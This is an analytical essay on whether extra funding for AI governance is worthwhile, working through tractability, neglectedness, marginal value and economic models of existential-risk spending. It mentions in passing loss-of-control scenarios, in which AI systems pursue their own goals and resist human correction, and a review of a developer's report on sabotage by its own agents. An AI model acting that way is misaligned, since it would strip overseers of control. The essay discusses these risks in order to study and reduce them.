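# Tractability of AI governance work and the value of additional funding for it

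## What tractability and marginal value mean in AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and company rules under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Suppose a donor wants to know whether an AI governance intervention, meaning paid work that tries to change those rules, is a good use of $1 million. That is roughly the size of one new grant. Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, put the usual size of a first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026.

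Donors to this work mostly want to prevent very large harms. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop or correct them. Another is misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. A third is concentration of power, in which a government or small group uses AI to entrench itself permanently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists all three, along with war between great powers. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI soon. Many other researchers put the chance at a few per cent or less, and some think any number is too speculative to be worth giving.

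### What the money can pay for

Some of the work produces ideas and texts. Policy researchers try to find out which rules would help. The summer fellows of the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, each carried out a supervised research project between June and August 2026, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Legal drafting turns a policy idea into language that a legislature can pass and a court can apply. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals included legal drafting, along with work on how liability and antitrust law bear on AI. Researchers working towards international agreements study what states would have to build before they could make binding commitments to one another. Barnett and Scher focus mainly on an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments could use to jointly halt frontier AI development. One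 of their research questions is which computing hardware inspectors would need to watch once a halt began.

Other grants put people near the decisions. Fellowships place experts in government. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST, 2026) announced that two AI advisers had started in June at the state's emergency services office and its technology department. One of them, Michael Chen, had done two other kinds of work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. The first was standards and audits, which let outsiders test a developer's claims. Chen helped review one developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its own AI agents. The second was work inside companies, where staff or outside advisers change what developers require of themselves without a legal requirement. Chen advised leading developers on their frameworks for assessing and disclosing catastrophic risks.

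Political work includes direct advocacy, public campaigns and election spending. Direct advocacy means asking officials for a particular decision. One result an advocate might want is the letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), in which members of both parties pressed the House leadership to act, though we can't tell from the letter alone who prompted it, if anyone did. Public campaigns address voters and readers instead of officials. MIRI, which began as a technical research group, has shifted towards policy and communications since 2023. Election spending tries to change who holds office. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a political funding group whose backers include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million by its own count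 on the 2026 midterms in support of candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, and that ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. A rival network that wants lighter regulation spent at least $54 million. A million dollars would be a large gift to a fellowship programme but less than two per cent of what Public First spent, so "AI governance" is too broad a label to describe what a donor is funding.

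### The terms

To compare such different purchases, the donor needs a common measure of the good they do and a way to work out how much of that good a dollar buys. The AI figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point of that risk, so a fall from 5% to 4.99% is a fall of one basis point. About eight billion people are alive, so one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rates a one-basis-point cut in extinction risk as valuable as an extra $1 trillion a year of world output, but warns that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain.

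Scale, or importance, is how much good solving the whole problem would do. If AI poses a 5% existential risk and a full solution would eliminate it, the scale is 500 basis points, or five basis points for each 1% of the problem solved.

Tractability is the percentage of a problem that extra resources would solve, divided by the percentage increase in resources. If 1% more money and labour solves 0.02% of the problem, tractability is 0.02. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. 80,000 Hours calls it "solvability" and asks how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. Its scoring table ranges from all of the problem to 0.01% of it, so tractability can make a large difference to the estimated value of extra resources.

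Neglectedness is how few resources a problem already receives, which determines how large a percentage increase each additional dollar provides. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares research on cancer, which gets over $80 billion a year, with research on tuberculosis, which gets about $800 million. An additional $1 million increases cancer funding by about 0.00125% and tuberculosis funding by about 0.125%. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people, but that offsets only part of the hundredfold difference in funding. If total spending on AI governance were $200 million a year, a donor's $1 million would increase it by 0.5%.

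Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, while average value is the good done per unit so far. If $200 million of spending lowers existential risk by 20 basis points, the average cost is $10 million per basis point. The next million might lower it by only 0.05 of a basis point, or $20 million per basis point, because earlier funders took the better opportunities. In a 2016 talk, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the example that the first book on superintelligence was a big event, but the hundred-and-first would not be. He also pointed out that people who argue about whether a cause is a "high priority" are often answering different questions. Climate change may deserve far more of the world's total spending than some obscure problem, but the next dollar may still do more good on the obscure problem, and this marginal comparison is the one a donor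 with a million dollars needs.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a law is worth one basis point, and an advocacy grant raises its chance of passing from 80% to 90%. If the law passes, the grantee may well claim the whole basis point in its annual report, but the grant's expected impact was a tenth of a basis point. Often the same success would have come later without the grant, in which case the grant's impact is limited to the years in between. And if another funder would have paid for the same project, the donor's money has in effect gone to whatever that funder supports instead.

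### The product

Multiplying the three factors gives the quantity the donor is after:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ dollar) = good done ÷ dollar

"Per cent of the problem solved" is in the denominator of the scale term and the numerator of the tractability term, so it cancels. "Per cent more resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. With the invented figures, scale is five basis points per per cent solved, tractability is 0.02, and a million dollars increases resources by 0.5%. Their product is 0.05 basis points per million dollars, or $20 million per basis point, which is the marginal price given above.

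The equation holds for any problem because it only multiplies and divides by the same quantities, a step Cotton-Barratt himself called mathematically trivial. All the information is in the values of the three factors. Splitting the question up can help when the overall value is hard to estimate directly. In public health, a donor can look up what past programmes achieved per dollar and skip the factors. 80,000 Hours names political advocacy as a case where this is extremely hard because the circumstances keep shifting, and there it may be easier to judge the factors one at a time.

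80,000 Hours insists that all the factors describe the same problem, but judging them separately makes it easy to change the problem's scope from one factor to the next, particularly in AI governance. Suppose the 500 basis points cover every danger from AI, and the donor borrows a tractability figure meant for all AI safety work, including technical research. If all that work receives $1 billion a year, a million dollars increases its funding by 0.1%. A donor who divides by the $200 million spent on governance alone will use 0.5%, which makes the grant look five times as good as it is. The donor can count only governance spending, but the tractability figure must then describe what governance spending alone can do.

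Importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) started out as a funder's checklist. The EA Forum's reference entry *ITN framework* traces the three factors to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, written under the Open Philanthropy name, keeps the checklist informal, with no formula to combine its three considerations: how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, how little attention other funders pay it, and whether there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to significant progress.

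The formal version comes from Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which set out to estimate the value of research on questions such as nuclear fusion, where nobody knows how much work a solution will take. He assumed that an extra dollar's chance of producing the solution this year is k/z, where z is the total spent so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not been trying to reproduce the checklist, and he took the match as some evidence that the checklist was sound. The evidence is fairly weak, because the neglectedness term follows directly from his assumption of diminishing returns, but the formula gave tractability a numerical meaning it had lacked. 80,000 Hours built its scoring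 system on this formal version.

### Three questions inside the word "tractable"

A donor who hears that AI governance is tractable, or that it is hopeless, should ask which question the speaker is answering, because the answers can differ. The speaker may be addressing whether anyone can solve the problem, whether governance can supply part of the solution, or whether more money would help now.

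Whether anyone can solve a problem is partly a scientific question. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a problem that is huge and little studied, but that many scientists believe is very hard to solve. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways a problem can be intractable. Building a perpetual motion machine is probably impossible with any amount of funding. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but only with far more effort than is being made now, so a small increase would achieve almost nothing. Barnett and Scher think that learning to build superhuman AI safely could take decades of dedicated research, which would make the technical side of loss of control more like interstellar travel. This is a large part of why they turn to governance, because a halt would give researchers more time.

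Governance can reduce risk only if a rule changes what developers or states do and that change makes AI systems or their use less dangerous. Every company might obey a new reporting law without the risk falling at all. To test for this, grantmakers ask for a theory of change, meaning the steps by which spending is supposed to produce its result. Coefficient Giving listed it first among the criteria in its request. Barnett and Scher compare several strategies and judge that a light-touch approach, close to present policy, is easy to implement but leaves the risks of misuse and loss of control high. They rate a coordinated halt as low on both risks but difficult to implement. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour the halt, but the general pattern is plausible. A record of easy legislative wins may therefore be weak evidence of whether governance can lower the risk.

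Whether more money would help now depends on who is available to spend it and how receptive officials are. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post from Coefficient Giving, says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, including policy advocacy in many neglected countries. If that is right, a donor may achieve little by adding a million dollars to the pool, but a good deal by finding or assembling a capable team. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight because it has found that a cause that seems to be making no progress in its second year may advance in its fifth. Its example is its early funding for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. Coefficient Giving is assessing work it paid for, however, and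 the victories alone do not establish how much its money contributed to them.

Even good answers to all three questions would describe only the field as a whole, while a donor funds particular projects within it. *Evaluation frameworks*, an essay on the limits of the three factors, observes that people generally choose between interventions, not causes. Cotton-Barratt's talk treats the value of a project as roughly the product of how good the area is, how good the intervention is within that area, and how good the team is at carrying it out. He concludes that it may be better to turn down a mediocre team even when the area and the plan are exciting. In the invented example, the field's marginal price was $20 million per basis point. A grant five times as effective would cost $4 million per basis point and one a fifth as effective would cost $100 million, though both applicants could truthfully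 say that they work on the same large and neglected problem.

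## Whether a large risk makes governance work worth funding

Either applicant could skip the arithmetic and argue that AI may kill everyone and few people are working to prevent it, so the work deserves more money. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) makes this argument for AI safety as a whole ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). It compares worldwide spending of just over $100 million in 2024 with an economist's estimate that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, about $290 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. It concludes that the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times the worldwide total.

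Written out for governance work, the argument from scale runs roughly like this:

1. AI poses a large existential risk, say 5%.
2. Removing a risk of that size would do an enormous amount of good.
3. Governance work tries to remove some of the risk, and it receives little money.
4. Therefore governance work should receive more money.

Someone can accept the first three statements and still reject the fourth. The first two describe the problem, and the third describes the purpose of governance work and how little funding it gets. The fourth also depends on more funding lowering the risk by enough to be worth the cost, which the first three don't establish. The money has to change the rules and the new rules have to work, and a donor can doubt either step whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

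Suppose donors spend $100 million to reduce the 5% risk. If the money removes 1% of the risk, it buys a reduction of five basis points at $20 million each. If it removes 0.001%, it buys 0.005 of a basis point, at $20 billion per basis point. The risk is the same in both cases, so a donor can't tell from its size which price is right. Raising the risk to 10% would halve both prices, but one would still be a thousand times the other. A gap that wide is plausible, since 80,000 Hours' solvability scores span a wider range.

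Low spending gives the missing premise some support, because returns diminish as spending grows. But spending would also be low if funders had looked for projects worth funding and found few.

### Two economic arguments for spending far more

The forum post's estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a working paper by a Stanford economist. Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing a death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the country should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones puts no value on future generations in this calculation. He also cites a precedent from Covid-19,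 when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 is what complete removal of the risk would be worth. To turn it into a budget, Jones has to know how far spending reduces the risk, and he is open about assuming the answer. His abstract justifies the 5% a year only "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In the body of the paper, the best level of spending satisfies

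s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The term η measures tractability as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01, but prints the figure with a question mark in his equation. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its income. If η were 0.001, it should spend less than 0.2%.

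Jones's full model replaces η with two other assumptions. The first is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and the second is how much of that share would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on it for one year. He sets both at a half. He has no data for either, and allows the first to vary from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.99, which is nearly every possible value. With the baseline figures and a danger ten years away, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65.1% of them.

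In 33.1% of the simulations, however, the best level of spending is zero, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, the recommended level falls to zero even though the risk is still 1%. The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending is pointless, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed effectiveness.

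The March 2025 draft also fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at today's income. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The budget therefore costs four times its benefit and can't be the best one. This is probably because the model counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. With the full cost included, even the first dollars would return only about 40 cents each, so the best budget at Jones's baseline would be zero unless spending were more than about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. The correction doesn't affect the $100,000 valuation, which doesn't depend on the model, but it makes the headline budgets much less secure.

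Jones's effectiveness figure also has little bearing on what the next $1 million would accomplish at a policy institute, because it is a guess about spending on the scale of a national economy. In his baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces the risk by 25 basis points, which is more than $1 trillion per basis point.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches still larger figures. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) It calculates what share of consumption a benevolent planner acting for humanity would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk from a future with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over decision-making, and a further 1% chance that it does so 50 years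 later because people can no longer correct it. The planner would then give up at least 10% of consumption for every growth rate and discount rate tested. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is about 25%. If the immediate risk is 10% and there is no later risk, the share rises to 87.5%.

These shares are so high partly because the planner is protecting an economic boom as well as people's lives. In the safe future, consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year forever. The willingness to pay to avoid the two 1% risks ranges from about 12%, with slow growth and an impatient planner, to over 98%, with very fast growth and a patient one. A donor who doubts the boom has reason to discount the larger figures.

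Growiec and Prettner assume even more about effectiveness than Jones does. In their model, the planner pays and the risk falls to zero. Their calculation doesn't relate the amount spent to the amount of risk removed, and they say that nobody can yet definitively answer whether alignment, meaning making an AI system's goals compatible with human flourishing, is achievable. They still conclude that the world is colossally underinvesting in safety and alignment research, but that conclusion needs evidence that the research would work. A patient with an incurable disease might give everything she owns for a cure, but that doesn't show that any clinic can provide one.

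Economists can model how effort reduces risk, but they still need a basis for estimating how strong the effect is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer that divides its computing power among making systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. When the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Gan describes the numbers as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", and the size of the fall depends on his assumption about how quickly safety research reduces risk. Even if that assumption is right, a governance donor would still need to know whether a grant could get a developer or regulator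 to move the computing power.

### When a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable

The argument from scale also assumes that reducing a risk is worth more when the risk is higher. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that for people who care about the long-term future, reducing a risk is often worth less when the risk is higher.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth almost a thousand centuries of human life if the risk is 0.1% per century, but four if the risk is 20%, because humanity probably won't last long.

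Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The expected gain is therefore f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

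For a donor who measures success in basis points of risk removed, each basis point is worth less when risk is high, because the people saved from one disaster will probably soon meet another. Removing one basis point is worth 1/2,000 of a century if the risk is 20% per century, but 1/100 of a century if the risk is 1%. The gap widens if later centuries are better than this one. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 of today's centuries at a risk of 20%, and 49,950 of them at a risk of 0.2%.

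A large risk can still make reducing it very valuable if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad doubts that the danger will be both short and followed by near-perfect safety. People who think current risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He finds that the hope of humanity growing wiser lacks detail. He also objects to an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety, because it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the risks that worry most people come from technology.

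Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that can manage the other risks. That omission matters a great deal for anyone funding AI governance. Jones treats AI risk as a one-time event. If that is right and the world afterwards is much safer, getting through the transition could secure a very long future. If developers instead keep building new and more dangerous systems, the world is closer to Thorstad's simple model, and a rule that prevents disaster for ten years and then lapses is worth much less. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios in which AI behaves well for decades and then fails are closer to this second case.

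In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) makes related criticisms of how people calculate these values: they confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignore the other dangers that survivors would still face, and neglect how population might change. These criticisms weaken claims that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable much more than claims that it is very valuable. In the simple model, removing 1% of this century's risk is still worth 1% of a century, or a year of life for the whole of humanity. A donor who counted only people alive today has even less to correct, because their calculation never included the long future.

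### Whether anyone knows how large the risk is

Premise 1 requires a probability estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no one has an estimate good enough for public policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, or on a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. Human extinction through AI has no comparable past cases, and no reliable theory covers it. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records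 on other questions was 0.38%.

Those records don't show who is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate very rare dangers without anyone detecting it.

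These disagreements could easily change a donor's decision. If $100 million removes 1% of the risk, each basis point of risk removed costs about $8 million when the risk is 12% and about $260 million when it is 0.38%. This thirtyfold difference is still much smaller than the thousandfold difference that tractability made in the earlier example, so a donor who spends weeks refining a p(doom) estimate may be working on the less important number.

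Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to governments. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, while a company or other private decision maker may find a rough forecast useful. A donor is a private decision maker, but if the grant pays for advocacy, the grantee has to persuade officials who need reasons they can defend in public. The weakness of the probabilities then makes the work less tractable, because a costly rule that rests on a contested number is harder to pass and easier to repeal.

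Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. There is good reason to agree with her, at least for donors. A donor who declines to name a probability still has to decide whether to fund the work, and either choice makes sense only if the risk falls within some range. Stating that range lets other people challenge it.

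The uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay fairly asks how they can be confident about the effect of restrictions when the forecasts are so poor, and suggests that policies should also be good ones if the risk turns out to be high. A donor who is unsure about the risk has some reason to prefer work that would be useful whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but shouldn't automatically rule out work that is useful only at 10%.

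Another comment on the essay points out a gap in the argument from scale. Policy needs an estimate of what an intervention would change, and p(doom) doesn't provide one. It is easy to say what would happen if nobody did anything about an asteroid, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of building a product that people will buy. A forecaster's 5% may already allow for that work and for the laws the forecaster expects governments to pass. If so, the number is the risk that remains after an unstated amount of governance, and a donor can't tell from it how much risk further governance could remove.

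### Tiny probabilities and present lives

If the stakes are large enough, multiplying them by even a tiny probability gives a large number, so almost any project looks worth funding. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether he exists. Philosophers call the willingness to accept whatever such reasoning implies "fanaticism".

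The objection is weak against premise 1 if the risk is around 5%, because people insure themselves against much smaller dangers. It is stronger against the chance that a particular grant prevents the catastrophe. At $20 million per basis point, a $1 million grant lowers the risk by five in a million. At $20 billion per basis point, it lowers the risk by five in a billion. No donor could observe an effect of either size, so the smaller claim is hardly easier to refute than the larger one. If the donor also counts trillions of future people, even the smaller claim seems to justify the grant, and so would a claim a thousand times smaller.

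One reply is that large spending against existential risk can be justified without giving any weight to future generations. According to Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this point using ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role*. Jones's own calculation has the same form. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion for the whole population. The US government should therefore be willing to pay either of the two prices in the example, $20 million or $20 billion per basis point, but not the $1 trillion implied by Jones's baseline.

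Counting only present lives caps the value of preventing extinction. A grant that lowers extinction risk by five in a billion then prevents 40 deaths in expectation, and one that lowers it by five in a trillion prevents 0.04. A small enough probability therefore makes a grant a bad buy, which meets the objection to fanaticism. As a comment on the forum post points out, a grant must meet a higher standard for a donor than for a government, because some health charities can save a life for far less than $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's reply, like Jones's $100,000, concerns what a reduction in risk is worth and leaves open whether funding can achieve one.

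The size of the risk is relevant to the decision, because the larger the risk, the smaller the share of it a programme has to remove to justify the same spending. Suppose a donor is willing to pay up to $1 billion per basis point of risk removed. A $100 million programme then has to remove a tenth of a basis point, which is 0.02% of the total if the risk is 5%, but 2% if the risk is 0.05%. A donor who believes the 5% figure can therefore be quite pessimistic about governance work and still think it worth a closer look.

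The closer look can be very valuable. Suppose the donor thinks that, of the two prices from the beginning, $20 million per basis point has a 10% chance of being right and $20 billion has a 90% chance. Spending the $100 million immediately would remove about half a basis point of risk in expectation, nearly all of it from the optimistic case, at an average price of about $200 million per basis point. If a $1 million investigation could reveal the true price first, the donor would spend the $100 million only in the optimistic case. The expected outlay, including the investigation, would fall to $11 million for almost the same reduction in risk, or about $22 million per basis point.

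Real investigations of political work are never so conclusive, and the donor still has to base the one-in-ten chance on evidence that money can change policy and that the policy would make AI safer. A donor who chose that figure because the stakes are high would be relying on the argument from scale again.

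## Putting a number on tractability

The donor's one-in-ten chance was a guess about tractability. No record of past results can replace it, because nobody has yet lowered AI risk by a known amount for a known sum. Cotton-Barratt shows how to get a rough figure for one-off problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. He suggests that lobbying for a systemic change may be such a problem. Giving every child a laptop would be expensive, but it doesn't need his method, because people can estimate roughly what it would cost.

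### The logarithmic model

Assume a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Total spending below D achieves nothing, and spending that reaches D solves the problem completely. The donor doesn't know D but believes it lies between a lower figure, a, and an upper figure, b.

Cotton-Barratt treats every doubling within that range as equally likely to contain D. If the range runs from $100 million to $100 billion, D is as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion. Treating every dollar as equally likely would instead imply a 90% chance that the problem costs more than $10 billion, which is a strong claim to make with almost no knowledge of the cost.

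The rest is counting. The range from a to b contains ln(b/a) ÷ ln 2 doublings, where ln is the natural logarithm. Spending that has reached x has covered ln(x/a) ÷ ln 2 of them. The chance that x is enough is the share covered:

chance of success at x = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Using the range above, suppose the field has already spent $1 billion. (All the inputs in this section's examples are illustrations, not estimates.) A billion is ten times a, and b is a thousand times a, so someone judging before any work began would have given the first billion a one-in-three chance of success. The next $10 million raises total spending by 1% and adds ln(1.01) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.14 percentage points, to that chance.

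But the donor now knows that the first $1 billion didn't solve the problem, which rules out every difficulty below that amount. The remaining range runs from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the same $10 million has a ln(1.01) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.22%, chance of solving the problem. The failure so far should make the donor more pessimistic about the problem as a whole, but it raises the estimated value of the next dollar because the model assumes that the difficulty is below b, so the same total probability is spread over a smaller range.

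Before updating on the lack of success so far, the next dollar's chance of success is proportional to 1/x, the neglectedness term in Cotton-Barratt's formula. Disagreement about the worst case, the upper limit b, has a limited effect because b enters through a logarithm. Raising b a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, lowers the $10 million's chance of success only threefold, from 0.43% to 0.14%. Cotton-Barratt concludes that this part of tractability will rarely change a final estimate by more than a factor of about ten.

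The model uses equal chances to keep the arithmetic easy. Real beliefs about difficulty probably peak in the middle, and Cotton-Barratt accepts errors of about a factor of two there. He suggests using the model only if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. The example narrowly fails this test, since each of its three tenfold ranges has a one-in-three chance. The model also treats money as effort on one fixed task. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) instead models an agent who has to brainstorm approaches to the problem, which is closer to the position of policy researchers still looking for rules that would work.

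### From doublings to cost per basis point

In the example, the next doubling, from $1 billion to $2 billion, has about a 15% chance of solving the problem. If the problem is a 5% existential risk, the next dollars spent would reduce it at a cost of about $9 million per basis point. This estimate assumes that $100 billion of governance spending would certainly remove the whole risk, which hardly anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this doubt with another factor, p, the probability that spending up to b would ever succeed. Tractability is then p ÷ ln(b/x). If p is 13%, the next doubling solves about 2% of the problem in expectation.

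A donor can skip the range altogether and guess how much of the problem a doubling would solve. Call that share s. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal price is

cost per basis point = (existing spending × ln 2) ÷ (s × risk in basis points)

For a 5% risk, which is 500 basis points, this gives:

| Existing spending | A doubling solves 2% | A doubling solves 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $21 million | $416 million |
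| $1 billion | $69 million | $1.39 billion |

The ln 2 is there because the first dollars of a doubling do more than the last. In the 2% case, going from $300 million to $600 million removes ten basis points at an average cost of $30 million each, but the cost of each one rises from $21 million to $42 million along the way. The tractability of 0.02 in the opening example means that a doubling solves about 1.4% of the problem.

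The columns differ by a factor of twenty. With $1 billion spent and an upper limit of $100 billion, lowering p from 13% to 0.7% produces that difference. No plausible change in b would produce the same difference. People who disagree this much about the tractability of AI governance are therefore probably disagreeing about whether governance can succeed at all, and arguing about how many billions it would take won't bring them closer to agreement.

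### How quickly returns diminish

The rows depend instead on the assumption that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, so that the price rises in proportion to spending. For a single problem, this follows from not knowing D. AI governance contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that a field will show roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary in difficulty by several factors of ten, if the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and if no single success is worth far more than the rest. In such a field, people solve the easy problems first, and each further doubling of money then buys about as many solutions as the last. He names lobbying for a range of related policy changes as a possible example.

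The logarithmic rule is approximate even in his own examples. He imagines 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. When total effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas under the rule it would halve. He expects the rule to fail early and late in a field's development. In the evidence he cites, the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. AI governance is young, so its returns may be falling more slowly than the table implies.

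According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends health charities. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x^0.375, where x is spending, so it falls by 23% when spending doubles, compared with 50% under the logarithmic rule. If AI governance followed the flatter curve, starting from $21 million per basis point at $300 million of spending, a basis point would cost about $33 million at $1 billion, less than half the $69 million in the table.

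The same issue arises for individual organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes models that plot impact against funding as a curve from models in which an organisation has a funding gap to fill. A companion post, *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns*, argues that returns usually fall less steeply than talk of funding gaps suggests. A policy institute that has met its fundraising target may therefore still have a good use for another grant.

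### Kwa's hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that tractability varies much less than the ten-thousandfold range in 80,000 Hours' scoring table. The EA Forum's *Tractability* entry recommends the post, *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa starts with a typical problem, which one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and donors seldom find such a problem that is also large and neglected. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks humanity would do better than that with a thousand times the resources on nearly any problem it can solve in principle, even a Mars colony or the Riemann hypothesis. Most problems worth considering therefore have between a 1% and 100%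 chance of being solved per doubling.

If that lower limit applied to AI governance, it would nearly settle the question of tractability. At 1% per doubling and $300 million of existing spending, removing a basis point from a 5% risk costs about $42 million, which many donors who care about existential risk would gladly pay. The table's 0.1% column lies outside Kwa's range. Accepting that figure means believing that raising governance spending from $300 million to $300 billion would remove only about 1% of the risk, which sounds too gloomy if the only support is a general feeling that politics is hard.

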